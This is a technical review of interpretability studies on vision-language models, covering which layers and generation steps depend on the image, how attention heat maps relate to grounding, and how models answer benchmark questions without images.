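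The estimates have problems. The totals at the last layer range from 13.6 to 32.0 bits, but about 10 bits are enough to tell apart 1,000 equally likely answers, and these questions have far fewer plausible answers. Under the formula in the paper's appendix, the shared part equals the information from the image or from the text, whichever is smaller, so either the image-only or the text-only part should be zero. Both are above zero for five of the six types. According to the abstract, the combination makes up less than 2% of the total, but the paper's figures give between 2.5% and 11%. Wu, Zhang and Zhou advise caution about absolute values and put more weight on the shape of the curves, which was very similar in the two models.

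They also ran a knockout experiment that blocked the question tokens from attending to the image at all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They reasoned that if visual information normally moves into the question tokens, blocking it should increase the image-only part, the combination and the total. All three rose for relation and logic questions, with the total up 8.6% and 4.1% respectively. The total fell slightly for questions about choosing an attribute or a category.

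A more direct prediction is that text-only information should fall, because the question tokens could no longer receive anything from the image. For relation questions, it rose from 21.5 to 23.1 bits. The paper calls this compensation, but question tokens that never had access to the image have no visual information to compensate with. Much of the text-only information must come from the wording of the question, which often lists the possible answers. A large text-only share is therefore weak evidence that visual information has moved into the text.

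Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, found a much larger role for the combination. They took $V$ and $T$ from the image and text at the language model's input, so visual information that later moves into the question tokens still counts as coming from the image. Among the 26 models, those with more information in the combination tended to be more accurate on POPE and MMBench, with a rank correlation of about 0.75 on each.

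Xiu and colleagues also traced the parts layer by layer in four smaller models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B. The combination typically peaked in the middle to late layers and again at the last layer, on both MMBench and questions about medical images. The peaks therefore did not obviously shift for medical questions. However, the models answered those questions largely from language knowledge, so the questions may not have required much more use of the image.

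### Where models are sensitive to text in images

Differences between models are much larger for reading text. The text-removal experiments in *Where Vision Becomes Text* covered five models. If $p_i$ are the main directions that separate a photograph from its painted-out copy, each token's state $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{N}(h \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the difference. Directions obtained by painting over random parts of the photographs instead had almost no effect on reading. The table shows the layer where removal reduced accuracy the most on each of three datasets, and the loss in percentage points. The directions always came from the everyday scenes.

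| Model | Everyday scenes | OCRBench | InfoVQA (infographics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B (36 layers) | 18 (−69.6) | 30 (−30.8) | 4 (−22.0) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (28 layers) | 26 (−62.4) | 26 (−20.0) | 26 (−72.0) |
| Phi-4 (32 layers) | 8 (−44.3) | 1 (−4.0) | 10 (−18.0) |
| InternVL3.5-4B (36 layers) | 2 (−75.3) | 2 (−69.0) | 17 (−29.0) |

On everyday scenes, the sensitive layers were 16 to 20 in Qwen3-VL-4B, 3 to 9 in Phi-4 and 2 to 3 in InternVL3.5-4B. Qwen3-VL-8B was most sensitive at layer 17 of 36, close to the 4B version.

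The paper suggests that the difference comes from how visual features enter the language model. Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 receive all of them at the input, so the language model can start extracting text straight away. Qwen3-VL receives some at the input and adds more at its first three layers, a design called DeepStack. The image tokens are still changing in those layers, so the model may not start extracting text until they are complete. Qwen3-VL-4B also has a smaller peak of sensitivity at the layer where the last of these features are added.

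This explanation is a hypothesis, since the study did not compare the same model with and without DeepStack. The model receives all the extra features by the third layer, long before layer 16. Qwen3-VL-2B also uses DeepStack, but its largest drop on everyday scenes came at layer 26 of 28. The model families also differ in their encoders and training.

The most sensitive layer can differ widely between models. On the same everyday scenes, it was layer 2 in InternVL3.5-4B and layer 18 in Qwen3-VL-4B, although both models have 36 layers. It varied even more between datasets within Qwen3-VL-4B, from layer 4 on infographics to layer 30 on OCRBench. If one study reports an early layer for recognition in one model and another reports a late layer for reading in a second model, the difference may have nothing to do with the tasks.

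### Models without an image encoder

Removing the encoder has a clearer effect. In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) trained probes to distinguish 31 kinds of object and animal using the average state of the image tokens. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, probe accuracy was already 94.2% at the language model's input. In Gemma 4 12B, which receives almost raw patches, accuracy was 8.4% at the input and rose to 95.5% at layer 21 of 48. Two older models without encoders, EVE and Fuyu, showed a similar rise.

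The first layers of Gemma 4 12B represented images much as the earliest layers of DINOv2, a separate image encoder, do. Their representations also changed more than those of later layers when the researchers removed fine detail from the images. So the first half of the language model seems to do work that an encoder does in other models.

Ogata and Nakashima tested up to which layer Gemma 4 12B needs its image tokens. They added heavy noise to the tokens after one layer at a time and asked the model whether the thing in the picture was alive. Accuracy was no better than always giving the more common answer when the noise was added at any layer up to 22, but at least 95% when it was added at layer 24 or later. In Chameleon, which receives images as a sequence of discrete codes, accuracy recovered much earlier, between layers 8 and 11. Models can therefore depend on the image up to quite different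 layers, even for the same simple question.

Gemma's result isn't unusually late for its depth, though. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has an encoder, also depends on its image tokens for simple recognition until close to halfway, at about layer 15 of 32. Removing the encoder clearly delays the layer at which an object can be read out, but it may not delay the layer at which the model stops depending on the image.

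### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

The best evidence from probes that complex information appears later comes from diagrams. Yoshida and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on their own diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows. Probes could read the colour or shape of a node from a single patch in the vision encoder, but facts about an arrow between two nodes were much harder to read there. In the language model, most facts became much easier to read at the question tokens that named the relevant nodes. This fits both the text-mediated route and the idea that relations take more processing than attributes. With flowcharts, however, probes could read facts about arrows at above-chance levels in the encoder too.

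They then replaced the image tokens from which a probe could read a fact, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from replacing the same number of random image tokens. For the shape of a node, the extra loss was 52.0 points at the language model's input and 10.4 at layer 18 of 36. For the colour of an arrow it was 28.8 and 30.7, so the model still depended on those tokens halfway through. The extra loss for the style of an arrow, solid or dashed, halved over the same layers, and the number of tokens replaced could differ between layers and between facts. The colour result is therefore only tentative evidence of a shift to deeper layers for facts involving two nodes.

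Probes could also decode which way an arrow pointed, but the model answered that question correctly only 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. *CueClash* (2026) found a similar gap for depth in three-dimensional scenes. In both vision-language models it probed, the depth information reached the language model, but much of it was missing from the maps they drew.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested models on edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs. Asked to count, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right on 138 of 197 normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones, for which it usually gave the familiar number. In 49.8% of these familiar-number errors, a probe on at least one middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the figure was 62.5%. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers,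 so they could have done some of the counting themselves.

They also measured whether the change in the probe's reading between the normal and edited pictures predicted the change in the model's answer scores. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers, the link was weak at layers 12 to 23 and about seven times as strong at layers 24 to 35. Swapping the last token's state between the two pictures had little effect on the answer scores until about layer 21, and the effect more than tripled at layer 27.

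The model may still use the image in earlier layers, despite the late effect. After a swap at layer 10, the last token can still attend to the original image and question tokens in every later layer, which may undo the change. Zhou and colleagues swapped only the last token, so the experiment can't show how much the visual information in the other tokens mattered at earlier layers.

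## Image use during long chains of reasoning

Most of the experiments so far used answers of a word or a short phrase. When a vision-language model writes out its reasoning first, it can attend to the image again at each new token, so how much the image matters can vary across the text as well as across layers.

Suppose the model answers the parking question with "The sign bans parking from Monday to Saturday. Sunday isn't listed, so you can park." It has to get the days from the sign to write "Monday to Saturday", but it may need only the words it has already written to add "so you can park". The second sentence involves more inference than the first but could use the image less.

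### A cutoff in depth and a cutoff in time

Osaka and colleagues test this by combining two cutoffs, a layer $\ell$ and a position $\tau$ in the generated text. They use attention knockout to stop the generated token at position $t$ from reading the image at layer $k$ whenever

$$k \ge \ell \quad \text{and} \quad t \ge \tau$$

With $\ell = 1$ and $\tau = 65$, the model generates 64 tokens normally, then cannot access the image at any layer. With $\ell = 44$ and $\tau = 1$, it cannot access the image from the first token of its answer, but only at layer 44 and above. In both cases, the question tokens can still access the image unless the researchers block them separately.

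In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, posted in November 2026, Sammani and Deligiannis apply the cutoffs one at a time and delete the image tokens instead of blocking them. After a given number of generated tokens, the time cutoff deletes the image's stored keys and values from every layer. The depth cutoff deletes the image tokens from a given layer onward, starting in the prefill. This means the question tokens can't attend to the image in those layers either, so a drop in accuracy could come from the missing image's effect on how the model processes the question, how it reasons, or both.

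### Attention during the answer

Sammani and Deligiannis studied eight models: four sizes of Qwen3-VL, three of InternVL-3.5, and Molmo2-8B. They prompted each model to describe its thought process briefly and then answer. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the text already generated kept rising. Attention to the image was strongest in the intermediate layers and relatively weak in the last ones throughout the answer.

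Some of the decline over time would happen even if the image tokens' scores stayed constant, because the softmax divides each score by the total, and every new token adds to that total. Suppose that before this division, the image tokens have a combined score of 20 and the prompt text has 80. The image gets 20% of the attention. If 300 generated tokens later add another 100 and the image's score stays at 20, its share falls to 10%.

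The averaging could also hide a late rise in attention to the image. Sammani and Deligiannis aligned the responses at the first token, but responses end at different positions, so a burst of attention at the final answer would be spread across many positions in the average. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence of such a burst, reporting that smaller models attend to the image only intermittently while reasoning, then strongly when they write the answer. Larger models spread their attention more evenly across the reasoning and the answer.

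*Anchoring What Matters* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. These versions gave the image more attention than the original did while generating text. The version rewarded specifically for using the image gave it the most, especially in the middle and later layers.

### Removing the image partway through

The time cutoff tests whether the declining attention to the image still matters. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's scores when it lost access to the image at every layer after a given number of generated tokens.

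| Image removed after | WeMath | LogicVista | MMStar | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.30 | 50.89 | 68.00 | 73.82 |
| 50 tokens | 64.60 | 34.38 | 64.20 | 73.92 |
| 100 tokens | 69.89 | 42.86 | 66.33 | 73.61 |
| 200 tokens | 71.67 | 49.11 | 68.00 | 73.92 |
| 300 tokens | 71.95 | 50.67 | 67.60 | 73.82 |

Models needed the image for longer on the mathematics and logic benchmarks than on HallusionBench or MMStar, which tests both perception and reasoning. Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that intermediate steps in mathematics and logic often require another look at the image.

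However, many responses had probably finished before the later cutoffs. The study reports the average share of the prompt that each cutoff removed, counting a response as zero if it ended before the cutoff or grew longer than usual. For Qwen3-VL-8B on HallusionBench, this share was 53.5% at 50 tokens but 1.3% at 200. The unchanged score at 50 tokens is therefore good evidence that the model no longer needed the image, but the one at 200 provides almost none. On LogicVista, the share was still 18.2% at 200 tokens, so the recovery there is stronger evidence.

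Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a different prompt in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*. They told models to think step by step and removed the image at various points, using 300 questions from each benchmark. Removing it after about 200 tokens had almost no effect on accuracy. In a separate test, cutting off the reasoning at 300 tokens instead of 1,024 lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 11.3 points on WeMath and 7.4 on LogicVista. Reasoning after token 300 was evidently still useful in many responses, and most of that useful reasoning seems to have relied on text.

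The 200-token mark isn't a general rule, though. In the November study, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 51.56 on LogicVista normally, 45.98 when it lost the image after 200 tokens, and 47.54 when it lost it after 300. On two video benchmarks, losing the video after only 50 tokens had little effect on most models' scores, but Qwen3-VL-32B's score on MVBench, one of the two, fell from 68.0 to 62.5.

### Removing the image from the last layers

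The depth results bear more directly on whether multi-step tasks need the image at deeper layers. The next table again gives scores for Qwen3-VL-8B, with the image missing from roughly the last 5, 10 or 15 of its 36 layers for the whole run.

| Layers without the image | WeMath | LogicVista | MMStar | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.30 | 50.89 | 68.00 | 73.82 |
| Last 5 | 73.05 | 47.54 | 67.47 | 73.50 |
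| Last 10 | 70.52 | 39.96 | 64.47 | 71.29 |
| Last 15 | 52.13 | 26.12 | 57.20 | 68.87 |

Without the image in the last 15 layers, the model lost 20.2 points on WeMath and 24.8 on LogicVista, but only 10.8 on MMStar and 5.0 on HallusionBench. In seven of the eight models, scores fell more on both WeMath and LogicVista than on either of the other two benchmarks. The exception was Qwen3-VL-2B, which scored only 33.71 on LogicVista to begin with, so its score there had little room to fall.

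These losses aren't directly comparable, because guessing earns more on some benchmarks than on others. HallusionBench questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing gives about 50%. The other three are multiple choice, where guessing gives about 25% if there are four options. One way to adjust is to divide the loss by the most the model could have lost before it was only guessing:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{cut}}}{s_{\text{full}} - c}$$

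where $s_{\text{full}}$ is the normal score, $s_{\text{cut}}$ the score after removal and $c$ the score from guessing. This gives about 96% for LogicVista, 43% for WeMath, 25% for MMStar and 21% for HallusionBench. The order stays the same, but the gap between WeMath and HallusionBench shrinks from a factor of four to a factor of two.

Because models can beat chance without an image, the score with no image would be a fairer value for $c$, but the study doesn't report it. If Qwen3-VL-8B can answer many HallusionBench questions without the image, its small loss there is weak evidence about which layers use the image.

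Differences in depth also complicate comparisons between models, because 15 layers is a larger share of a shallower model. Removing the image from the last 15 layers leaves it in roughly the first 13 of 28 layers in Qwen3-VL-2B (about 46%), the first 21 of 36 in the 4B and 8B versions (about 58%), and the first 49 of 64 in the 32B version (about 77%). This doesn't affect comparisons between the four benchmarks within one model, since the cutoff is at the same layer for all of them.

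Even so, the 32B model lost 20.4 points on WeMath and 25.9 on LogicVista, about as much as the 8B model. When the image was removed from only the last 10 layers of each model, the 32B model's WeMath score hardly changed and the 8B model's fell by 1.8 points. The 8B model still had the image for about 72% of its depth, a smaller share than the 32B model had when it lost 20 points. The larger model therefore seems to need the image to a greater relative depth on these problems.

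The results are fairly good evidence that WeMath and LogicVista depend on deeper layers than HallusionBench does, but weaker evidence that the number of reasoning steps is the cause. WeMath's figures can contain labels and measurements, and the late layers may be needed just to read them. Sammani and Deligiannis didn't separate questions that require reading text in the figure from those that don't.

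The need to write out an explanation may also contribute, as it did in the removal experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, although worse explanations didn't always lead to wrong conclusions in those experiments. Removing the image can also change how much a model writes. Without the image in its last 15 layers, Qwen3-VL-4B's average response on HallusionBench grew from 109 tokens to 268, and its score fell from 74.55 to 68.03. The longer responses may have included guesses about visual details that were no longer available to the model.

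### When the answer itself has to read the image

Osaka and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-32B's direct and step-by-step answers to the same questions, which avoids differences between benchmarks. For direct answers, their knockouts showed that the question tokens, but not the answer tokens, needed access to the image, up to about layer 44 of 64 for synthetic scenes and layer 24 for TallyQA's photographs.

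When the model answered step by step, however, blocking the generated tokens from accessing the image lowered accuracy on both synthetic counting and TallyQA, even though the question tokens could still access it. The loss disappeared when the researchers kept the instruction to reason but forced the response to begin with "Answer:". The model therefore needs the image during the answer because it writes out intermediate steps, not because the prompt asks for reasoning.

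Another synthetic task helped show when this need ends. The image has four quadrants, and the first question asks which one contains the only red triangle. The researchers supplied the answer to the first question, such as "lower_right". The second question asks how many blue objects are in the same quadrant. That quadrant contains two other objects, so the model has to determine their colours.

Accuracy fell by 16.7 percentage points when Osaka and colleagues blocked the image just before the model wrote the first of these colours, but didn't fall when they blocked it after the model had written enough to determine the count. When they also prevented the question tokens from reading the image, accuracy fell by 29.0 and 1.4 points, respectively.

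A later cutoff also leaves less text in which to make a mistake, and the model may already have settled on an answer. A comparison of responses at the same position, after 64 tokens, partly addresses these problems and shows that the content of the text matters as well as its length. Among responses that had already stated the necessary colours, 42 were correct with or without further access to the image. Among those that had stated nothing useful, the number of correct answers fell from 27 to 23 without further access, or from 62 to 29 when the question tokens had been blocked.

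Blocking the image during a step-by-step answer also did little harm when the prompt listed every object's attributes. It did more harm when the list left out the colours or was replaced with unrelated text of the same length. On GQA questions about photographs, however, blocking the image did little harm even without a list, provided the question tokens could attend to the image. The evidence that models need the image while answering is therefore clearer for counting than for visual questions in general.

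### The same words with different information behind them

Besides the written text, the model can keep visual information in the internal states of the question tokens and the generated words, including details that the words don't mention. Osaka and colleagues tested this by replaying the same opening text under different conditions.

They collected the first 64 tokens of responses to 100 images, some from runs in which the question tokens had access to the image and others from runs in which they didn't. They fed each opening back to the model under both conditions, recomputed the states, and blocked the image from token 65 onward. Although the opening text was identical in each comparison, this block did more damage when the question tokens had no access to the image. In 43 of the 67 errors under that condition, the response stated that the quadrant contained only the object from the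 first question.

The two conditions also differed in accuracy before the later block, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result still makes it hard to judge how much a model needs the image from its text alone, because two responses can contain the same words while one has much more visual information in its internal states. In InternVL3-14B, whether the question tokens had attended to the image made a difference at the start of the answer but not at later cutoffs, so the lasting effect may be specific to certain models.

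Osaka and colleagues also swapped the image while the model was answering. They kept the text and its states, but replaced the image tokens' keys and values at every layer with those from an edited picture, where the objects in the relevant quadrant had different colours and so a different count was correct. The swap shifted the model's answers towards the new count if it was made before the model had written any of the colours, but not after the model had written enough of them.

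Blocking might lower accuracy just by disrupting the model, a problem that swapping the image avoids. When the edit changed the colour of an object in an irrelevant quadrant, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, within the margin of error. The earlier shifts therefore came from the content of the new image. Because the researchers replaced the image at every layer at once, the experiment shows when the model used the image, but not in which layers.

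### Whether reasoning moves the depth cutoff

Osaka and colleagues first posted their paper in July 2026 and had recast it by October. An earlier version focused on whether step-by-step reasoning makes a model use the image at deeper layers. It defined a boundary as the layer from which the researchers could block the image and keep accuracy within 0.05 of a target.

The target can be either the accuracy of the model's direct answers or that of its step-by-step answers with full access to the image. The choice makes a large difference because reasoning can raise accuracy. The table gives the boundaries for counting objects of a given colour.

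| Model | Layers | Direct answers | Reasoning, to match direct accuracy | Reasoning, to keep its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36 | 25 | 33 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 20 | never matched | 26 |
| InternVL3-14B | 48 | 36 | 34 | 36 |
| InternVL3-38B | 64 | 45 | 46 | 44 |

In the three largest models, reasoning moved the boundary by at most two layers when the target was the accuracy of direct answers. The same was true for counting shapes. This is evidence that longer reasoning does not always require the image at deeper layers.

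But Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on colours rose from 80% to 95% with reasoning, and to keep that improvement the model needed access to the image up to layer 52, nine layers deeper than for direct answers. On shapes, reasoning raised accuracy from 84% to 89% and moved this boundary by only one layer. On 100 yes-or-no questions from GQA, reasoning moved the boundary from layer 40 to the shallower layer 28 and lowered accuracy from 84% to 80%. The model needed the image for only about the first 32 generated tokens on these questions.

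It is unclear exactly which connections produced the boundaries for direct answers. The earlier version describes blocking only the generated tokens, but the current version reports that this hardly affects direct answers and that the question tokens matter instead. In a control experiment, the researchers moved the blocked attention to a dummy position instead of letting it flow to the remaining tokens, and the overall pattern stayed the same. This makes it less likely that the extra attention to the remaining tokens caused the pattern.

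In the earlier version, the task was always to count, but the attribute varied. Reasoning helped most with attributes that the Qwen2.5-VL models could name reliably and hardly at all with size or angle. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B received the attributes as text and no image, reasoning helped with all of them. Writing out steps therefore seems to help once the model has turned the visual details into words, but it doesn't make up for details that the model can't name.

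### Forgetting the image

If the model has already written down the facts it needs, it can ignore the image without harm, but if it missed a detail or wrote it down wrongly, it may carry the error through the rest of the reasoning. Tian, Zou and colleagues call the decline in attention to the image "visual forgetting" in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) and argue that it causes many of the errors reasoning models make.

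Tian and colleagues interrupted three reasoning models at commas, full stops and line breaks and made them answer immediately. On MMStar and HallusionBench, accuracy peaked partway through the reasoning and was more than 2% lower by the end. GPT-5 classified the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1, as 55% perception errors and 33% logic errors. In most of the perception errors, the model had given the right answer at an earlier interruption. Tian and colleagues call this a loose measure, because each question had several interruptions and one lucky guess was enough to count as an earlier right answer.

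They also reinserted the image at four points during the reasoning, which raised accuracy by about 1.5%. They take this as evidence that forgetting is the fundamental problem, but the gain is small for that and may have another cause. Unlike the original image tokens, the tokens of a reinserted image can attend to the question and the reasoning so far. Processing the image in the context of the question may help the model even if it hadn't forgotten anything.

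A vision-language model may write that it is re-examining the image without doing so. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested models that wrote this and found that they mostly continued from their earlier text. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking fell from 88.8% to 34.1% in this test. Models recovered to nearly their normal accuracy when a user explicitly intervened, so they could still use the image late in a response.

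## What layer findings say about trusting a model's visual grounding

An attention heat map is a common way to check an answer about an image. It highlights the patches that received the most attention at one layer, or on average across several. If a vision-language model answers "no" to the parking question and the map highlights the sign, that doesn't show that the model read the sign correctly. It might have misread the sign, or it might have given the same answer without the image.

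### Correct attention with a wrong answer

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that answer incorrectly have failed to find the evidence. It used questions from the VisualCOT dataset about text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics. People had drawn boxes around the part of each image needed to answer the question. In the deeper layers of six models, patches inside the boxes received more attention than other patches, even when the model answered incorrectly.

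To find the layers that located the evidence best, they used a measure called AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|P^{+}||P^{-}|}\sum_{i \in P^{+}}\sum_{j \in P^{-}}\mathbb{1}[a_i > a_j]$$

Here $P^{+}$ is the set of evidence patches, $P^{-}$ is the set of all other patches, and $a$ is the attention a patch receives. The result is the probability that a random evidence patch gets more attention than a random other patch, so 50% is chance.

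| Model | Layers | Best layers | AUROC, best layers | AUROC, average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 14, 15, 17, 19 | 92.1% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 13–16 | 92.2% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18, 22, 24 | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 49–53, 55, 56 | 88.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 17, 19, 21, 23 | 80.3% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 35, 37, 40, 41, 47, 53, 58 | 84.7% | 69.0% |

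The best layers are in the first half of LLaVA-1.5-13B but more than three-quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so "deeper" refers to different relative depths in different models.

AUROC measures only how the patches rank by attention, so a high score doesn't mean that most of the attention went to the evidence. Suppose 10 of 100 patches contain the evidence, and each gets more attention than all of the other 90 except one attention sink. The AUROC is 89/90, or about 99%, even if the sink gets most of the attention.

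Liu and colleagues then tested whether highlighting the evidence would help the models use it. Their method, Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), averages the attention from the best tenth of the layers, smooths the result and darkens the parts of the image that received little attention. The model answers from the darkened image. Across eight models and four datasets, VEA raised exact-match accuracy by an average of 5.67 percentage points. The gains ranged from 3.6 points for InternVL3.5-14B to 11.1 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose score rose from 38.5% to 49.6%.

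Darkening an image adds no detail, so the improvement suggests that the original image often contained enough information for a correct answer. The improvement is weaker evidence that the models had already found that information. Extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models took too much memory, so Liu and colleagues used attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B for those models. The largest gain therefore came from another model's attention. The prompt for the darkened images also included an instruction to use only words from the picture, which could by itself produce more exact matches.

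*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports a similar failure when models write out their reasoning. In some cases the model attended to the right region but described the wrong attribute.

### How well attention predicts errors

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found that scattered attention on a heat map was not a useful warning of errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Across 3,090 examples, correctness had a correlation of −0.01 with how widely attention was spread and 0.00 with the number of separate regions it covered. The attended patches did matter to the answers, since masking the top 30% lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11.3 in PaliGemma-3B.

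Probes on the models' internal states predicted errors much better than the attention measures did. On POPE, the best probe for LLaVA-1.5-7B separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.50 for the attention measures. PaliGemma-3B's probe reached only 0.74. These probes predict whether an answer is correct, not whether it depends on the image, so they may also rate a correct guess as reliable.

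In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) tracked attention through long chains of reasoning. They tested Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and GLM-4.6V-Flash on 300 questions each from MathVista (mathematics with figures), HallusionBench and MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Two annotators drew boxes around the parts of each image needed for the answer.

Raghu and Pandev chose which layers to measure by computing each layer's AUROC for locating evidence on 100 VisualCOT examples and taking a block of six layers around the peak. Counting from zero, the blocks were layers 0 to 5 in both Qwen models and layers 15 to 20 of 40 in GLM. They link the early peak in Qwen3-VL to its design, which adds visual features at several of the first layers. By the same measure, the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B located evidence best at layers 18, 22 and 24, so deep layers are best at finding evidence in some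 models but not all.

In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, attention to the evidence fell by more than half between the first reasoning token and the last answer token. The largest fall was 90.8%, for GLM on HallusionBench. Attention to the whole image fell at nearly the same rate, although Raghu and Pandev argue that the decline is specific to the evidence. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, attention fell by 85.7% for the evidence and 86.8% for the whole image. Much of this decline could occur because attention is spread over more tokens as the text grows.

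Measuring attention at layers 0 to 5 may also miss much of the visual processing in the Qwen models. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B needed the image for chart reading until around layer 26 of 36. Low attention in the first few layers would not show whether the model was still using the image at layer 20.

Attention to the image did little to help predict errors. As a baseline, Raghu and Pandev used the average entropy of the response, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. They trained a simple predictor on one benchmark and tested it on another, in 18 combinations. Adding attention to the image improved the predictions in only four.

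Among GLM's confident answers, low attention to the image was associated with more errors on MMMU-Pro but not on MathVista. On MMMU-Pro, 33% of the low-attention answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the others. On MathVista, the figures were 0% and 8%. The low-attention groups contained only six and eight responses on average, but there was also a penalty for low attention on MMMU-Pro for GLM and Qwen3-VL-8B in a statistical model fitted to all the responses. On a mathematics problem, a model may be able to take the numbers from the figure early and do the rest in text.

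Raghu and Pandev also tried rejecting the 5% of accepted answers with the least attention to the image and accepting others in their place. With GLM, this lowered the error rate on MMMU-Pro by 1.9 percentage points but raised it by the same amount on MathVista. The rule helped in 6 of the 18 combinations, so users would need to know in advance whether a task requires the model to keep attending to the image.

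### Whether the answer depends on the highlighted region

A more direct way to test a heat map is to hide parts of the image and record which ones change the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) did this with chest X-rays in *Attention Without Grounding*. They covered each patch in turn and compared its effect on the answer with the attention it received. For the medical model MedGemma-4B, they averaged attention over layers 10 to 20 of 34.

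On one dataset, the correlation between a patch's attention and its effect was −0.10 for MedGemma-4B and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less. On a second dataset, MedGemma-4B's correlation was +0.06. Attention was therefore a poor predictor of which patches mattered, but the correlations are too small and inconsistent to establish that patches with more attention matter less.

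Comparing attention with radiologists' boxes can mislead too, unless the test includes control boxes. On the first dataset, MedGemma-4B's high-attention area covered 3.7% of the box around the finding and 5.2% of a random box placed far from it. Two X-ray classifiers did concentrate on the marked regions in a related test, so the X-rays or the scoring alone probably don't explain the vision-language models' weak results.

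LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, had a higher correlation between attention and the effect of covering patches, at +0.14. This is weak evidence of visual grounding because covering patches had almost no effect, and the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

*AnswerMap* (2026) makes a heat map without using attention. It cuts an image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone and asks whether the thing in question is there. Each cell's score is the product of two probabilities:

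$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the row containing the parking sign and 0.8 for the column, the cell where they cross scores 0.72.

The map was tested by deleting the highest-scoring eighth of the image and asking the original question again. With Qwen3-VL-4B, this changed 53% of the correct answers on TextVQA. Deleting the region with the most attention at one chosen layer changed 19%, and deleting a random region changed 8%. On GQA, deleting the high-attention region changed 3.0% of answers, no better than the 4.5% for a random region. The attention maps used raw weights, so attention sinks may explain part of this poor result.

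Attention can be a much better guide to what a model relies on when the model has a component trained to find the relevant regions. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes such a model, which scored 83.8% on V\*, the test of small details in large images. The score fell to 36.5% when the regions its visual grounder attended to were masked, but only to 77.7% when the same number of random regions were masked. Whether a heat map is informative therefore depends on the model and how the map was made, and a masking test like this can settle the question for a particular case.

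### Answering without the image

The simplest behavioural test is to leave the image out. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. On average, the models described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time, with no sign of doubt. Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages.

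They also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average, but this figure includes what they would have scored by guessing. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 76.0% on MMMU-Pro normally and 47.9% without images, which is 63% of its normal score. Subtracting the 25% expected from random guessing among four options from both scores lowers that share to 45%.

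When GPT-5.1 was tested without images, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks if the prompt acknowledged that the image was missing and told it to guess. An auditor who uses only that prompt could underestimate how much a model can answer from the text. In the most extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on chest X-ray questions without any images. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it beat the leading vision-language models and scored over ten points higher than radiologists did on average.

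B-Clean filters a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On what remained of MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, down from 61.5% and below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter also removes questions a model got right by luck, so it leaves mostly questions where the text points to a wrong answer. The cleaned score therefore probably understates the model's visual ability.

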